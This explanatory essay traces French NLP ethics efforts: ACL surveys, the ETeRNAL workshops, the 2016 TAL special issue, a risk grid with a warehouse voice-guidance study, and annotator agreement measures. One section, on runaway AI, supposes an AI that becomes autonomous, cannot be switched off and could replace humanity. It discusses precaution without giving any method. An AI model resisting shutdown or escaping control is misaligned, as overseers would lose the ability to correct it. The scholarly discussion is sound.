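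The committee had promised a report in 2022, but it was still compiling the answers that July, according to ACL's *2022Q3 Reports* (2022). By early 2023 its members had annotated every question and were resolving their disagreements, according to ACL's *2023Q1 Reports* (2023). They presented the findings in Toronto on 11 July 2023, almost eighteen months after the survey opened. They also released a full report, which *ACL 2025 Ethics Tutorial* (Benotti, Ducel and colleagues, 2025) lists among its teaching materials. The report's title, *Yes, We Care (more)!*, suggests a comparison with 2015, but the questions had changed too much for the two sets of answers to measure a trend.

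Benotti and colleagues used some of the results to justify their 2023 tutorial. When the committee asked what its most urgent tasks were, 50% of respondents wanted more resources and discussion to raise awareness and clarify review policies, 36% wanted training materials for authors and reviewers, and 26% wanted more outreach. The tutorial paper does not give the number of respondents, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error. The question also presupposed that the committee had urgent work to do. The answers give a reasonable idea of what interested members wanted from the committee, but not of how many members were interested.

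All three surveys closed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they describe an earlier period. ACL (2025) later issued a questionnaire for the audience of its ethics tutorial in Vienna, but only to help the presenters prepare. People who choose to attend an ethics tutorial are also an even more self-selected group than those who answered in 2015.

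## What did the ETeRNAL workshops and the TAL special issue produce?

While Fort and Couillault were surveying researchers about ethics, Fort was also organising forums where they could discuss it. She ran ETeRNAL (*Éthique et TRaitemeNt Automatique des Langues*), one of five workshops at TALN 2015 in Caen, with Gilles Adda, her co-author on criticism of Mechanical Turk, and Maxime Amblard of the University of Lorraine. A special issue of the journal *TAL* came out in 2016, and a second workshop was held in 2020.

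### The first workshop

Fort's call for papers, *Workshop on NLP and Ethics* (2015), returned to Michel Simard's questions from the study day and also asked whether researchers should be whistleblowers. Papers had to meet the same criteria as TALN's research articles.

At least four of the papers were about personal data. One dealt with free online translation services, and another with software for anonymising the Orléans recordings. Cyril Grouin, Aurélie Névéol and a colleague studied the risk that someone could identify patients from de-identified French clinical reports.

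Amblard had faced a version of this problem in his own research on schizophrenia and language, as he describes in *Pour un TAL responsable* (Amblard, 2016). His team studied interviews in which patients talked about their lives. Even without names, the interviews contained enough biographical detail to narrow a search to a few people, and they also revealed sensitive facts about relatives. The team considered mixing several interviews together so that nobody could reconstruct a patient's life. But the features they wanted to study appeared in the logical sequence of each story, so mixing would have made the data useless.

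People often told Amblard that he was being overprotective, since few outsiders would bother to read such a corpus. He replied that programs might soon extract the biographical details automatically, and that other personal data were becoming easier to find and compare with them. The same level of anonymity would probably have been acceptable ten or fifteen years earlier. That change is a good reason for caution, because a laboratory cannot recall a corpus once others have copied it.

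*Annotateurs volontaires investis et éthique de l'annotation de lettres de suicidés*, by Cohen, Pestian and Fort, discusses a project in which people labelled the emotions in suicide letters. The annotators were unpaid volunteers who wanted to help research, and were either mental health professionals or relatives or friends of someone who had died by suicide. The paper considers the role of their empathy, the possible effects of the work on them and how others might use the results, then examines the corpus with the Ethics and Big Data Charter. The quarrel over Mechanical Turk had mainly been about pay, but better pay would not prevent the distress that a bereaved volunteer may feel when doing this work.

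The workshop led to a blog, *Éthique et TAL*, and a group of seven formed around it. The members were the three organisers, along with Couillault, Névéol, Hugues de Mazancourt and Jean-Yves Antoine, a computer scientist at the University of Tours.

### The special issue

Fort, Adda and Kevin Bretonnel Cohen edited *TAL et éthique* (2016), the second issue of the journal's volume 57. *Call for papers, TAL journal special issue on NLP and ethics* (Fort, 2015) listed subjects including plagiarism detection, fact checking and speaker identification. The issue's three papers cover only a small part of that list.

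In their editorial, Fort and colleagues shift the burden of proof to anyone who thinks NLP can do without ethics, because they found nothing about the field that would exempt it from the ethical questions other sciences face. This is a fair reply to people who take the lack of public scandals as evidence that there are no problems, though it does not prove that any particular project is harmful.

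The editorial's subtitle, "between truisms and taboos", separates problems that everyone knows about, such as privacy and badly paid platform work, from applications that nobody questions. Its example of an unquestioned application is speech synthesis for patients who are about to lose their voice to a degenerative disease. These patients can record their voice so that software can later speak for them. Clinicians had warned that the recording session could be a shock, and that hearing the voice afterwards could disturb both patients and their families.

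#### Amblard on responsibility

Amblard argues that researchers are not responsible for every use of their work, but can't completely disown those uses. One of his examples is a company that sold T-shirts on Amazon's British site. A program generated the slogans by varying "Keep calm and carry on", and the company printed a shirt only when somebody ordered it, so nobody had to check the slogans. One of them encouraged rape. Probably nobody involved supported the message, but somebody had to answer for it. If that person is whoever supplied the algorithm, Amblard writes, researchers are responsible for the tools and theories they release. Machine learning makes responsibility harder to assign because the program's behaviour comes partly from a corpus, which can't be held responsible.

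He also describes a 2008 French government contract, worth €220,000, to monitor opinion on education and research. The work included finding opinion leaders and whistleblowers online. A researcher might see this as an interesting technical problem, since it requires a program to extract meaning from messages on any subject. Amblard argues that the choice of problem already serves a political project, and that a dictatorship could use the same method.

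Amblard insists most on the safeguard of *loyauté*, which roughly means that a program does what users expect and nothing hidden from them. Experts can check this if they have the code. For a system that learns from examples, they also need the training data, and Amblard wants developers to make that data available even when it is private. This conflicts with his own experience, since he found no way to make his patients' interviews safe to share. Controlled access for inspectors might resolve the conflict, though he doesn't propose it.

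#### A grid of risks

Lefeuvre-Halftermeyer, Govaere and colleagues (2016), in *Typologie des risques pour une analyse éthique de l’impact des technologies*, offer researchers a grid for looking for harms systematically. Their approach is consequentialist, judging an act by its effects rather than by duties and rules, as deontological ethics does. They chose it because they thought it difficult to apply moral principles to new technologies whose effects were still poorly understood. An earlier version of the grid, which Lefeuvre, Antoine and Allegre (2015) presented at ETeRNAL in *Ethique conséquentialiste et traitement automatique des langues*, covered only negative effects. The 2016 version also includes benefits.

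| Who or what is affected | Kind of risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Physical | Voice-guided warehouse workers strain their backs |
| Individual | Cognitive | Children who rely on word prediction may not learn to spell |
| Individual | Psychological | A patient hears a computer speak in the voice they have lost |
| Society | People's relations with one another and with society | A program reveals who wrote an anonymous post |
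| Society | The social system as a whole | Errors in machine translations spread into the language |

Once researchers have identified a risk, they should estimate its "criticality", its probability multiplied by its severity. This usually takes an experiment. The paper's main example is a study by INRS, the French institute for workplace safety, of warehouse workers who collect goods for delivery to supermarkets. A synthetic voice tells the workers where to go and what to take, and they confirm each step aloud. INRS compared five sites, some with voice guidance and others with paper lists or radio tags.

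Technically, the system was a success. It cut picking errors by two thirds, to 0.3%, and raised output by 15% to 20%. Speech recognition failures took up only about two minutes of a worker's seven-hour shift. Workers also had both hands free, which made boxes easier to lift.

However, each confirmation triggered the next instruction within 0.7 seconds, so the workers' own replies kept them rushing. The total weight they lifted rose by more than 15%. They could no longer see the whole order in advance and plan a stable pallet with the heavy goods at the bottom, so unnecessary handling increased by 30%. About 70% had ringing or buzzing in their ears more or less regularly, and 84% noticed that relations with managers had worsened and that they talked less with colleagues.

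Most workers accepted the machine's voice, though outsiders had worried it would seem impersonal. They wanted it to stop saying "please", which wasted time. Most did not want to return to paper, perhaps because they earned a productivity bonus. INRS could not tell from accident statistics whether voice guidance had caused more injuries, because warehouses had started using more temporary staff and publicity about back and joint problems had led more people to report them.

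The study is convincing evidence that a tool can harm people while working exactly as intended, but weaker evidence that the grid is useful. INRS published its findings on voice guidance in 2009, six years before the first version of the grid, so the example does not show that NLP researchers could have used the grid to predict the harm. Still, using the grid would at least have led them to ask about workers' backs and ears, which an ordinary evaluation of speech recognition leaves out.

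#### How much do annotators really agree?

Before researchers train or test a program on a corpus, they often have several people annotate the same passages and measure how far they agree. Mathet and Widlöcher (2016), in *Évaluation des annotations*, explain why the raw percentage is misleading. Two people who choose between two labels without reading the text will agree about half the time. An agreement of 75% is therefore only halfway between guesswork and perfection. Measures such as kappa correct for this with the formula

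A = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ),

where Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ the agreement expected by chance. A score of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Suppose two annotators agree on 90% of items. If both use each label half the time, Aₑ is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and the corrected score is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. If both use one label 90% of the time, Aₑ rises to 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and the corrected score falls to (0.9 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

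A medical example shows why this severity can be useful. Two doctors examine the same 10,000 people for a rare disease. Each diagnoses ten cases, but only five people are diagnosed by both. The doctors agree on 99.9% of patients (the paper's figure of 99.85% leaves out the five shared diagnoses), yet kappa is 0.5. Kappa is more informative here because a doctor who declared everybody healthy would also agree with either of them 99.9% of the time.

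But Mathet and Widlöcher show a limit of correcting for chance. They imagine a two-page text in which the labels are evenly balanced on the first page and split 90 to 10 on the second. Raw agreement is 90% on both pages, but the corrected score is 0.8 on the first, 0.44 on the second and a respectable 0.76 for the whole text. The annotators appear reliable on page one and mediocre on page two, although nothing suggests that they became less careful. The two researchers still recommend the correction, because they prefer false alarms to false guarantees, and advise checking the agreement on each label separately.

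They also warn against using kappa to score a program against a reference corpus. In their constructed example, a program that is right half the time gets a kappa of 0, while one that is right a quarter of the time gets 0.14. They had found misuses of agreement measures in peer-reviewed publications, which they do not name.

Mathet and Widlöcher themselves ask whether this counts as ethics. Fort and colleagues reply that careless science can have social consequences. A program that learns from badly annotated text will reproduce the errors, which could matter a great deal if the program matches CVs with job offers.

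### The argument about runaway AI

The editorial in the same issue of *TAL* also discusses a much larger risk. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter about the dangers of poorly controlled artificial intelligence. Fort and colleagues discuss the "singularity", which they describe as the point when an AI becomes autonomous, people can no longer switch it off, and it could replace humanity.

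They argue that if there is no singularity, AI may still be dangerous, but people can manage the risk. Research can continue while researchers assess each application, for instance with the grid, and look for solutions. If there is a singularity, in their view, the risk becomes infinite because nobody can go back. The precautionary principle would then require immediate curbs on any research leading towards one. The editorial adds that Amblard seems to doubt that a singularity will happen, and that a 2016 Stanford report seems to support his view.

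The grid multiplies severity by probability, so if severity is infinite, the result is infinite for any probability above zero, whether one in ten or one in a billion. The grid then gives a reckless project the same result as one with a tiny chance of contributing to disaster. For the same reason, doubting the singularity isn't enough to avoid the second branch. One would have to be certain that it was impossible, or treat the loss as enormous but finite, so that its probability matters again.

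Lefeuvre-Halftermeyer and colleagues treat the precautionary principle as part of consequentialism because it too is about effects, though the editorial might suggest that it falls outside. The disagreement is over what to do when nobody can estimate those effects.

Amblard is also more cautious than the editorial's summary suggests. He objects mainly to the assumption that an advanced AI would necessarily turn against people, and points out that humans already have plenty of conflicts among themselves. He considers the questions about a hostile AI major and says researchers cannot ignore them. He thought a system able to reflect on itself was still far off, and noted that AlphaGo, which had just beaten a world champion at go, could do nothing else. Today's general-purpose models are no longer limited to a single task. Even if an AI were not hostile, a loss of control could be irreversible.

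The editorial's conclusion is in tension with this argument. It recommends judging research case by case, and praises biologists for banning human cloning when the technique was mature and people were discussing actual experiments. This approach is sensible for harms that people can foresee and stop. But if a risk is irreversible, waiting for the technique to mature could mean acting too late.

### Who should deal with ethics?

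Some researchers thought ethics was a matter for official bodies or citizens, not scientists. Fort and colleagues answer in a footnote that scientists are citizens too, but this gives scientists no more say than anyone else. Fort and colleagues' better argument is that researchers are best placed to assess the technology's risks because they know the technology, though they should not do so alone.

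The warehouse study supports the second half of that claim more than the first. Workplace safety specialists found the problems by observing and questioning the workers, whereas a speech researcher looking only at recognition errors would have judged the system excellent.

Leaving ethics to committees also had a practical drawback. Lefeuvre-Halftermeyer and colleagues note that CERNA, the national committee for research ethics in computing, had paid little attention to NLP. France had several such committees, and the one at Inria, the national computer science institute, could forbid an experiment or the release of software. Amblard thinks such bodies are useful, but warns researchers not to assume that setting one up solves the problem.

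There was some evidence that researchers could change things themselves. According to the editorial, some had used the published criticism of Mechanical Turk to resist superiors who told them to use the platform.

### From French workshops to the ACL committee

Conferences other than TALN also made room for ethics. Workshops on the subject took place at LREC in 2016 and at the ACL's European conference in 2017, and LREC's organisers planned to add it to their list of topics for 2018.

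The French effort began before the European funding rules and public alarm about AI that Fort and colleagues partly credited, so those pressures cannot explain its origin. Adda and Mariani criticised Mechanical Turk in 2010 and the Charter dated from 2012, whereas the EU's Horizon 2020 programme started in 2014 and the open letter on AI appeared in 2015. The outside pressures better explain why conferences became receptive so quickly. A researcher who had to fill in an ethics form to get European money had a practical reason to attend a workshop, whatever they thought of the organisers' views.

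The second ETeRNAL was due to take place in Nancy in June 2020, but the pandemic moved it online. Participants could watch the invited talk and comment on papers in their own time, then meet for live discussions. Adda, Amblard and Fort (2020), in the proceedings of the *2e atelier Éthique et TRaitemeNt Automatique des Langues (ETeRNAL)*, introduce five papers. Their subjects were

- bias in the performance of speech recognition,
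- the scores used for coreference (working out which expressions refer to the same thing),
- the contents of text collected from the web,
- an attempt to replicate a tagging experiment for Alsatian, and
- thirty years of debate about voice identification in court.

The emphasis had moved from personal data towards the reliability and evaluation of the tools. This filled a gap noted in the 2016 editorial, since problems with data had until then received much more attention than problems with language processing itself.

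Jean-François Bonastre's paper on voice identification also returned to a dilemma from the editorial. When the police want a doubtful technology, researchers can refuse to work on it and leave it to less scrupulous people, or they can study it to expose its limits, knowing that others may misuse the results. Bonastre had taken part in a public warning about voice identification in 2003. Seventeen years later, Adda and colleagues were still asking whether the field had made those limits understood.

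Dirk Hovy, of Bocconi University in Milan, gave the invited talk. He discussed the growing influence of neural networks, which people treat as black boxes without really considering the biases they create or amplify, and the new responsibilities this gives researchers. Névéol organised a group test of the participants' unconscious gender bias about science. The organisers assumed everyone was biased and wanted to measure by how much. Such a test may make people more alert, but it cannot show whether their software treats men and women differently.

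Fort also taught the subject, which the 2015 surveys had shown was rarely taught. She gave a course at a French summer school in 2021, *Éthique et Traitement Automatique des Langues (et de la parole, un peu)*, and taught there again two years later. In her slides for the second course, Fort (2023) wrote that NLP still had very few systematic approaches to ethics, and gave the 2015 risk grid as an example. Eight years after ETeRNAL, then, the grid was being taught but was not yet routinely used.

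The French group had more influence through the ACL. The organisers of NAACL 2021, the conference of the ACL's North American chapter, credited the French events with early work on ethics. Fort co-chaired the ACL Ethics Committee from 2021 to 2025, a period that included its international survey and the ethics tutorials of 2023 and 2025. By 2026, Névéol, another member of the small group behind the blog, was a co-chair of the committee. In France, ATALA held another study day on ethics in 2024, ten years after the first.
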